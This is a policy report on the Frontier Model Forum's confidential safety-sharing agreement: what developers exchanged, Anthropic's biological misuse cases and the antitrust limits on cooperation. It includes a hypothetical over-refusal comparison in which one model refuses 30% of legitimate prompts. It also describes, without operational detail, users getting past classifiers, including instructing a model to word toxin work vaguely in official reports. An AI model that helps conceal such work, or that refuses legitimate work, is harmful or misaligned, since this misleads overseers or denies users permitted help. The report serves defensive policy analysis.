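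The Frontier Model Forum says it built "legal and technical architecture" that allows candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and ensuring antitrust compliance. In February 2026, it said that it had put protocols and policies in place and that the system had supported secure, confidential exchange. Its privacy notice says that confidentiality obligations cover any personal data members share and limit its use to AI safety and security. The Forum's descriptions of its own system do not explain how it encrypts material, records who opens it or checks that recipients follow the rules.

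### A comparison with the Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams have faced similar problems for longer and have published many of their rules. Under their best-known scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender labels information to show how widely recipients may share it. The Forum has not said whether it uses the protocol, so this is only an example of how such a scheme can work.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association unrelated to the Frontier Model Forum, maintains the protocol. The table takes its definitions from the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and applies them to the invented virology jailbreak.

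| Label | Who may see the information | Effect on the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | An engineer who receives it cannot pass it to the colleague who would fix the flaw |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation | The company's safety team can work on it together |
| AMBER | People in the organisation and its clients who need to know | The company can also alert clients that it protects |
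| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not through public channels | It could reach a large number of security specialists |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Attackers could read it |

AMBER+STRICT looks like the best fit for the jailbreak, but under CISA's guidance, the managers of a sharing group need the sender's permission to pass material with this label to members. A company that uses it when sharing through a central body would therefore have to state that the other five firms may also receive the material.

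The labels are not legally binding. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) says that the US government follows them when they do not conflict with law or policy, because trust in how it handles data is important for working with its partners. As APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) points out, the labels specify only who may receive the information. For example, an AMBER+STRICT label would not specify whether a company may train a model on the jailbreak.

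FIRST developed a more detailed scheme to fill this gap. Its *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (2017) separated rules on handling, permitted actions, onward sharing and licensing. The final version, *IEP Framework v2.0*, explains that senders need to tell recipients more than how widely they may share information, partly because threat information can be commercially competitive. The Forum's nine permitted uses fall under permitted actions. It has published much less about handling, such as whether recipients must encrypt what they receive.

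Some industry groups have written the traffic-light labels into rules for their members. FS-ISAC, an information-sharing group for financial firms, restricts AMBER material to staff who need to know and to service providers under a contractual duty of confidentiality, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. Under its *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC circulates information without naming the member that supplied it. The *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) of CI-ISAC, an Australian group, also require anonymity. A member that accidentally receives another's sensitive information must destroy it promptly, discreetly tell the owner and not seek an unfair advantage.

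Anonymity would protect AI companies less. With only six members, each recipient knows that a warning came from one of five rivals, and a model's writing style or an unusual product feature may reveal the sender. But both groups publish their rules for confidential exchange without publishing what their members exchange. The Forum could do the same, perhaps after removing commercially sensitive terms.

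### Terms that remain unpublished

The missing terms would show how much protection and obligation the agreement creates:

- The full text. The Frontier Model Forum's list of publications includes the announcement and later briefs but not the contract. Outsiders cannot check its definitions or see whether members have amended it.
- Any duty to share. Sharing appears to be voluntary, but the contract could still require a warning in an emergency or a correction when a member learns that an earlier report was wrong.
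- Penalties. The Forum has not said what happens to a company that leaks information or uses it for a forbidden purpose. A company harmed by a breach might be able to sue, but it would first have to find out and then prove it.
- Retention. The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps personal data for as long as necessary and gives no fixed period. Its privacy notice does not say how long member firms may keep their copies, or how long anyone may keep a jailbreak that contains no personal data.
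- Access within each company. The Forum refers to "designated personnel" and to the teams building technical solutions. It does not say how many people this includes, or whether executives and product managers can also see the material.
- Onward disclosure and departure. The public terms do not say whether a recipient may show the material to contractors or government agencies, or what a company must delete if it leaves the agreement.

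## What is known to have been exchanged

The Forum has not published a list of what its members have shared with one another. The public record consists of a few sentences in its announcements, some research it helped fund, and one company's account of a warning it gave to other developers. The table shows whether developers shared each item with one another in confidence and how directly it concerns biology.

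| Item | Confidential exchange between developers? | Link to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Early briefings, before March 2025 | Partly, since they drew on published work | Indirect |
| Jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, February 2026 | Yes, according to the Forum | Unstated |
| Practice documents and datasets for dual-use prompts, February 2026 | Probably | Direct, alongside cyber |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No, outsiders can also get it | Direct |
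| Bacterial biothreat benchmark | Unknown | Direct |
| Laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio | No, the results are public | Direct |
| Anthropic's warning, May 2026 | Yes, through an unnamed channel | Direct |

Most of these items seem to be either confidential or about biology, but only the dual-use prompt resources and Anthropic's warning seem to be both. No public evidence links the warning to the 2025 agreement.

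### The early briefings

The first exchanges covered work the companies had already decided to publish. In its March 2025 announcement, the Frontier Model Forum called them "preliminary briefings of key lessons from member firm publications". Safety staff at the other firms could have read those publications themselves, so the briefings mainly ensured that the right people noticed them.

The Forum also said it had arranged "responsible notification" of researchers at other firms. In computer security, that phrase often means warning the makers of affected software before publishing a flaw, so they have time to fix it. The Forum gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the researchers heard about Anthropic's jailbreaks before the public did.

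OpenAI's threat reports were probably not about biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists six published between February 2024 and February 2025, with titles that refer to state-affiliated hackers, influence operations, deception and malicious use in general. A report with a general title could still contain a biological case, but Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it knew of no company that had previously published evidence of biological misuse. The jailbreaks are more relevant to biology, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards in general may also unlock dangerous biological answers.

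### The February 2026 update

On 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed the three categories of information the agreement covers and reported that its members "have successfully shared the covered information above". Read literally, this means companies had exchanged something in every category, including capabilities of concern, the one that mentions biological weapons. But its examples were security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and "enhanced safety protocols". It did not say that any company had told its rivals about a dangerous biological capability in one of its own models.

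A jailbreak repository is a collection of prompts that have defeated safeguards. It is more useful than a single warning because a company can test each new version of its model against the whole collection and see which prompts still work. Its usefulness depends on how many of the prompts were new to the recipients and how many concerned biology, but the Forum gave neither figure. "Enhanced safety protocols" could mean anything from a classifier's design to an emergency procedure.

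In the update, the Forum said it had used the agreement to develop resources for reducing the biological and cyber risks of dual-use prompts, including documents on emerging practices for model outputs and related evaluation datasets. This is the best evidence that the agreement has produced something on biology. The Forum hoped to share more about these resources later in 2026, but its list of publications, which runs to the end of July, includes nothing about them. Some may never appear there, since the Forum also said it planned to share tools too sensitive to release publicly.

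### Dual-use prompts and where to draw the line

A dual-use prompt is a request whose answer could help with either legitimate or harmful work. Someone who asks why infected cells keep dying before they produce much virus may be trying to make a vaccine or a biological weapon.

The Forum has not described its datasets, but a typical one would contain many such prompts, each labeled by experts according to whether a model should answer it. A company could run them through its model and count how many dangerous prompts it answers and how many legitimate ones it refuses.

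Suppose experts label 800 of 1,000 prompts as legitimate and 200 as dangerous. Company A's model refuses 190 of the dangerous prompts but also 240 of the legitimate ones. Company B's model refuses only 120 of the dangerous prompts and 20 of the legitimate ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts answered | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Legitimate prompts refused | 240 of 800 (30%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
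| Correct decisions overall | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Company B makes more correct decisions overall, but its model answers eight times as many dangerous prompts as Company A's. If each company had tested its model only on its own prompts, with its own labels, neither would have known that Company B's model was more permissive, though an attacker who tried both would soon find out. The comparison could also show Company A that it refuses far more legitimate scientists than Company B does.

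A dataset of this kind cannot settle cases that depend on who is asking. In Anthropic's third biological case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research aimed to identify genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system, and to test in mice whether deleting one of those genes weakened the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity, but the application focused on weakening the virus, and the company's classifiers did not block it.

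The fourth and fifth cases involved researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. An expert who saw only one of the researcher's technical questions might well have labelled it legitimate.

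Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical research, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A shared dataset can help companies agree on which questions are too dangerous to answer for the general public. But companies need information about the person and the institution to decide who should get an exception.

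### Two restricted test sets

The AI Safety Fund has paid for two biological tests that are too sensitive to publish in full. The four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors support the $12 million fund, which began in late 2023. The Forum took over its management after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

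The first test is the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that the test's developers worked with 57 expert virologists and that several AI models scored higher than most human experts. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's post *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* said the test was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on the biological safety of AI. The Forum's annual report repeated this in December, but neither document explains how to apply or who decides whether an applicant qualifies.

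Companies do not need to sign the 2025 agreement to use the test. xAI, which is not a Forum member, listed the test among its benchmarks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that all the frontier labs have cited its benchmarks and evaluations in the documentation for major releases. The test's use shows that developers can share a hazardous tool widely without publishing it, but it is not evidence that the confidential channel works.

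The second test, the bacterial biothreat benchmark, is harder to obtain. Nemesys Insights, a research company, developed about 1,000 prompts covering the stages of a biological attack. In June 2025, the Forum said that the dataset, the tool for using it and the related papers would come out after an information hazard review. It repeated this in its December annual report, although papers on the benchmark appeared that same month. One, Ackerman (2025), describes how the team generated the prompts. Another, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot test that used 1,010 of them.

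The method is public, but the pilot paper gives no way to request the dataset of prompts, and the Forum does not appear to have announced the result of its review. The Forum may have given them to its members privately.

The prompts are open-ended and have no answer key, which makes a leaked copy less dangerous but grading more expensive. In the pilot, 15 specialists scored the answers of an openly available model, which had refused only about 8% of the prompts. About 10% of its answers exceeded the more cautious of two thresholds that combined safety risk, accuracy and completeness. Ackerman and colleagues judged the overall risk relatively low but withheld the model's name because its low refusal rate could attract people who wanted to misuse it. The Forum's reporting tiers do not settle whether evaluators should name a model in this situation.

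### The laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported on AI companies' work on biological risk. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarised the story as tech firms "scrambling" to reduce the threat. By then, the results of the Forum's joint laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, had been public for more than six months.

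This study is the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, the only such study on the Forum's publications list. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, with funding from the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms, although the tasks used harmless substitutes for a dangerous virus. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials without help from staff.

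The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Before the trial, they expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but few people in either group did. The clearest sign that the models helped was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

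A company that warned its rivals about a high benchmark score would therefore give them useful but incomplete evidence. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site wrote that the result gave it some confidence that the models had not had a large effect, and called for laboratories to keep measuring. That confidence applies only to mid-2025 models, and the low completion rate limits it even for those.

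The publication plan resembled the Forum's reporting tiers. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. The board had ten members, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio. Both organizations were funders, so the board was not fully independent, though the other eight members outnumbered their representatives. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session. The researchers also released their statistical plan and analysis code.

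Hong and colleagues thanked staff at all six member companies for help with the study's design and operations. The companies can evidently cooperate on biological research, and the three whose models were used in the trial probably helped provide access to them without safety classifiers. But the trial was a public research project, and Hong and colleagues do not attribute any of this cooperation to the 2025 agreement.

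### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic published its report on misuse on 10 September 2026. It is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and covers cases ranging from espionage to fake dating apps. In the introduction, Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That statement could apply to any of the cases, so the individual accounts are better evidence of who received information about the biological ones.

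| Biological case | Stated sharing |
|---|---|
| 1. Platform serving virologists | Affected AI labs and government authorities |
| 2. Avian influenza research | None specific to the case |
| 3. Orthopoxvirus grant application | None specific to the case |
| 4. Venom research | None specific to the case |
| 5. Toxin redesign | None specific to the case |

The first case is the clearest public example of one developer warning others about a biological risk. The platform relied on a competitor's model as a fallback, so at least one other company had a direct reason to want the warning. Anthropic's section on biology does not mention the Forum, so it is unclear whether the company used the agreement.

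Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations. The platform was soon running again despite the warning, the bans and these takedowns, and its developers evidently still expected to find a model that would answer. This does not show that the warned companies failed to act, because the model may have come from a company that never received the warning or may have been one that anyone can download.

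Anthropic did not mention sharing information in the other four cases, but it may still have done so. In the second case, the researcher used Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic did not mention any use of a rival's model, so there may have been no obvious company to warn. The lack of any mention of sharing is harder to explain in the third case, where the reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers and shared infrastructure with a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Other developers might have found the same network on their own systems if they had received its technical details.

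Rivals could learn less about biological misuse from the public report than about some other kinds of misuse. For the dating-app operation, Anthropic published web domains and other technical details that companies could search for in their records, and said it had shared its findings with the other AI labs involved. For the biological cases, it withheld the names of institutions and countries to protect the scientists involved. The published descriptions could help another company recognise a similar pattern, but not find the same users.

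### Evidence that sharing makes models safer

The Frontier Model Forum made its strongest claim in May 2026, when it wrote that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In February it had said only that the shared information "supported" the firms' efforts. The Forum did not identify any of the improvements or say how many warnings members had sent and how quickly they had acted on them. The May claim covers every kind of risk in the agreement, so all of the improvements could have concerned cyberattacks rather than biological threats.

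It is still reasonable to believe that companies have shared useful information, because the Forum has described specific kinds of material and a recipient can easily test and block a working jailbreak. But member firms were also improving their safeguards on their own during that year, so to credit the exchange with an improvement, one would need to know what the recipient would have done without the warning, or at least how much sooner it acted because of it.

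The Forum's statement adds little because it would probably have said something similar if the benefit had been small. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% belief that sharing has made a large difference. Suppose too that the Forum would report concrete improvements with 95% probability if it had, and with 80% probability if it had made only a small one. After reading the statement, the outsider should believe in a large difference with probability

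(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

or 54%. These probabilities are invented, but any organisation that reports on its own success without figures faces the same problem.

Confidentiality explains some of the missing detail. A description of a weakness in biological safeguards that only some companies have fixed could help an attacker, and even an old example might reveal how a safeguard works. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding the yearly number of warnings or the typical response time, since an attacker couldn't use either to work out what to type.

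In a footnote to his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Meserole mentioned the private channel and referred readers to the February update for more details. Congress received no fuller account in writing.

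## How antitrust law limits exchanges between AI companies

The six members of the Forum compete for many of the same customers, so US antitrust law applies to what they tell one another, even when the subject is a dangerous virus. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers only joint action, so a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model because it is too good at virology does not break section 1, but two developers that agree to do so might.

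Companies can form an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything. Courts can infer one from what the companies did, and a private conversation followed by matching behaviour is common evidence. Such conversations can weaken competition, which depends partly on uncertainty about rivals' plans. A developer that fears a rival will launch in March may hurry to launch in February. If the rival reveals that its model won't be ready until June, the developer can take its time, and customers wait longer even though nobody has promised anything.

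### How courts judge agreements and exchanges

Taken literally, section 1 would forbid most business contracts, so the Supreme Court reads it as covering only unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", such as agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. In these cases, the plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that their prices were fair.

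Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, but the litigation can take years.

Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason if the companies have not agreed how to act on it. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that such exchanges can make markets more efficient. But in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), it ruled against cardboard-box makers that had told one another, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers, even though they had not agreed to charge the same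 prices.

Courts are more suspicious of information exchanges when a few companies dominate a market and when the information is recent, specific to one company and hidden from customers. A good warning about a biological jailbreak has all of these features, because it comes from one of a few large developers, it describes a current flaw, and the public cannot see it. It carries less legal risk if it doesn't disclose prices or plans.

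### Why a safety motive may not be a defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to offer low prices and then do careless work, which would endanger the public.

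The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. In its view, Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, and only Congress could make an exception for engineering. The rule of reason did not allow the defence that "competition itself is unreasonable", so the society would have lost even if it had been right about the danger.

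AI companies that agreed to slow down would face the same difficulty. Their best argument would be that competition to release models leaves too little time to test them for biological risk, but the Sherman Act protects that competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one contributor wrote that the engineers' case arguably stops agencies and courts from offsetting competitive harm with benefits of another kind. The same contributor worried that an exception for safety would invite many others.

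A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak does not need this defence. The warning helps the rivals make safer products, and no company has agreed to compete less. The engineers' case is a threat only to safety measures that work by suppressing competition.

### Biological exchanges from low to high risk

The table applies these rules to five things developers might do together. The ratings are an interpretation, because the details of an exchange can matter more than its type.

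| Exchange | Main antitrust concern | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on a jailbreak | Small if each recipient decides alone how to respond | Low |
| Comparing evaluation results | Detailed results may show how good a rival's product is | Low to moderate |
| Revealing an unreleased model's abilities or launch date | Rivals can adjust their own plans | Moderate for abilities, high for dates |
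| Agreeing on common safeguards | Companies may stop competing on safety or shut out smaller firms | Moderate to high, depending on the terms |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Customers get new products later | Highest |

Sharing a jailbreak carries more antitrust risk when companies also agree on how to respond. Suppose a warning names the customer who used the jailbreak. The legal risk stays fairly low if each recipient checks its own records and decides for itself what to do about the account. But if the companies all promise to ban the customer, they have agreed on whom to serve, and a court may treat that as a boycott.

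Companies can compare evaluation results with less antitrust risk if a third party collects the scores and returns only averages or ranges. Until 2023, federal guidance for health care described a safe way to survey prices and wages, and other industries used it as a model. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. Six AI developers could meet the numerical test, but data that old would give poor warning. Averages would also hide an alarming score from a single model.

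Information about an unreleased model is harder to share without antitrust risk. In the earlier hypothetical, where a model scored unexpectedly well on a virology test, a warning would also reveal to rivals that a stronger product was coming. The sender could lower the legal risk by telling only safety staff and leaving out the model's name. It would rarely need to give a launch date, because a rival can check its own model for dangerous virology skills without that date.

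Industries often agree on safety standards, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason. But companies can use such standards to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies filled a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. AI developers could similarly shut out smaller competitors by choosing a biological safeguard that only the largest companies can afford.

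A shared standard can also limit how much safety companies offer. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over the technology and to delay its installation. The case ended in a settlement. A comparable agreement among AI developers would be a promise that none will adopt a stricter classifier for biological threats until all of them do.

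Common rules on which biology questions to refuse raise a different concern, because legitimate scientists who find one company's model too restrictive could no longer turn to another. Losing that choice may be worth it for the most dangerous questions, but an antitrust court would count the loss. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body before September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

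An agreement to delay a release carries the most legal risk because it directly limits what customers can buy, and a court may treat it as illegal in itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the first lawsuit to test this. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down development, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay proposing it and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The suit does not concern the Forum's channel, and SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum.

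Companies fear private antitrust suits because plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal delay made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12, so the total loss is $120 million and the companies owe $360 million. A plaintiff would find it hard to calculate a loss from companies sharing information about a jailbreak, since customers lose little when a model stops answering dangerous questions.

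### The missing federal guidance

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* for companies to consult. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article calling for new legislation, argues that the withdrawal increased uncertainty, even though the guidelines were general and did not discuss AI.

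The withdrawn US guidelines on collaboration among competitors would have given the Frontier Model Forum limited protection. Their safe harbour for ordinary collaborations covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and the Forum's six members almost certainly exceed that. The guidelines were mainly useful for showing how the antitrust agencies would analyse a case outside the safe harbour, including what precautions the agencies expected when competitors exchanged information.

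The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement. They were still working on it in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no finished version seems to have appeared since. Several commenters asked for guidance on AI security, including the research organisation RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which works on biological and other threats.

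Guidance could also be unfavorable. In September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Another top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

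A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security points out that both often take months, far too long for a company that has just found a working jailbreak.

This objection is weaker for a permanent channel. The Forum could ask the Justice Department once to review its categories and procedures, and companies could then send individual warnings without asking again. The department set a precedent in 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. But the department normally publishes the request along with its answer, which may deter the Forum, since it has kept its agreement private.

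The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another kind of protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Just Security considers this process mostly unsuitable for AI safety because fast-moving researchers often have no formal contract to report. The Forum's members do have a formal contract, so they might be able to use the process for joint research. The notice would publicly identify them and describe their purpose. Filing it would not protect an agreement to delay a product, because that hardly counts as research.

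### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had similar fears about sharing information on cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against it. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Technical details such as the signature of a malicious program differ greatly from prices and business plans, and sharing such details is unlikely to help companies raise prices.

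This reasoning applies well to biological jailbreaks, but the statement covered only cybersecurity. It also described how two federal agencies intended to enforce the law, so it could not prevent suits by customers or state governments. Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this law, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

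The 2015 law probably does not cover most biological warnings. Its definitions focus on threats to computer systems and the data on them, and they exclude conduct that merely violates a consumer service's terms of use. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus leaves the company's computers working and its data intact. An attempt to steal the model itself would fit the definitions much better. Even for cyber threats, the law does not excuse price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans, which are also the riskiest information for AI companies to share.

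The law is also close to expiring. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse at times and renewed it for short periods. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law by ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has tied his support for a long renewal to new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year extension.

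A company planning a permanent exchange cannot rely much on protection that may disappear within days. Just Security nevertheless treats the 2015 law as a model for AI, as does a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026.

### Competition law in the European Union

The companies also sell their models in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2009 case about mobile phone companies that a single meeting at which competitors exchange sensitive information can be enough to break this rule. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The case did not involve price-fixing,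 so AI developers could also risk fines if they agreed on a ceiling for biological safeguards. European law does allow some restrictive agreements if they bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The Commission has also published detailed guidelines on information exchange, for which there is now no US equivalent. But according to the headline of Law360's report, the EU's antitrust chief says that competition in AI reduces risk, which is the opposite of the argument for a joint slowdown.

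### How the Forum limited its legal risk

The Forum's members cannot avoid antitrust law by acting through a non-profit. The Supreme Court treated the engineers' society's code as an agreement among competitors, even though the society was also a membership body. The Forum therefore had to make the exchange itself look reasonable.

The narrow scope that the Frontier Model Forum chose does much to keep competitively sensitive information out of exchanges between members. A member has no reason to mention prices or sales in a report about a jailbreak, and neither subject fits the agreement's three categories. The limits on how recipients may use a warning also help. These protections are weakest for capabilities of concern, because a useful report about a dangerous new ability may describe a product that the sender has not announced.

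Lawyers helped set the agreement's scope and protections, but the Forum has not said what they do now. They might check every message, attend every call or only train participants, and the choice affects how quickly companies can share information. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly, and busy researchers may not ask for permission if review is slow. The agreement should reduce this problem for warnings that clearly fit its categories, but a researcher with an unusual finding may still have to wait for a lawyer.

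The Forum's precautions cannot guarantee that a court will approve of what members do. A written purpose of improving safety would not protect two companies that used a call about biological risk to discuss launch dates.

### Distillation as a test case

This caution can extend even to efforts to stop distillation. American developers want to prevent rivals, especially in China, from training models on their outputs without permission. They have commercial reasons to cooperate on this, and also a safety reason, since a distilled model can acquire biological knowledge without the original's safeguards. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped narrow the gap to between four and six months.

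A single company sees only part of a distillation campaign. Suppose an operator spreads 300,000 requests a day equally across three developers, and each developer investigates any operator that sends more than 200,000 a day. Each receives only 100,000, so none investigates, but together they could see that the operator had passed the limit. Just Security lists information that they could usefully compare, including signs that accounts are linked, the networks those accounts use and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies with the same hash can tell that they almost certainly received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

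In April 2026, press reports said that Forum members were sharing information to detect distillation. Meserole's spoken testimony in June suggested that cooperation was much more limited. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" just to discuss how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. In a footnote to the written testimony, Meserole asked for more clarity on distillation in particular.

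Both accounts can be true, because members may have exchanged some signs of distillation after careful legal review without discussing what to do next. Just Security's claim that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation is stronger than Meserole's quoted words and hard to reconcile with the April reports.

The distinction between detecting distillation and countering it makes legal sense because a company that learns to recognise a suspicious network can still decide for itself whether to block it. But if three leading American developers agree to cut off a Chinese developer, they are jointly refusing to deal with a competitor, and they would need to convince a court that they were stopping theft and not just protecting their lead.

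Some countermeasures carry even more antitrust risk. For example, developers could slow distillation by first releasing their strongest models only to trusted partners. But if several companies have similar models, a foreign developer needs access to only one of them, so the plan works only if they all limit access together. According to Just Security, this coordination could resemble a restriction on output, which a court might judge illegal in itself.

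Biological warnings should be easier to share than warnings about distillation. Someone who uses a jailbreak to ask about viruses is usually not a competitor of the AI companies, and blocking the prompt does not keep a rival product off the market. Meserole's testimony is therefore strong evidence that companies are cautious about sharing information on distillation, but weaker evidence that antitrust fears hold back warnings about biology.

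### Is antitrust law the real obstacle?

Just Security calls antitrust fears "a central factor" in the lack of cooperation, but says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit it. Its main evidence is that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust law is a barrier, and that employees often mention their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record meetings. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees at different companies.

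These reports are believable, but they come from people with reasons to emphasise the law. A company that would rather keep an advantage than help its rivals can say that its lawyers object, which sounds better than admitting its motive. The article also comes from people who had developed their own legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the 2026 bill.

Others think antitrust law already leaves the companies ample room to cooperate. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that they can do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight, according to a summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The companies also disagree with each other.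 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

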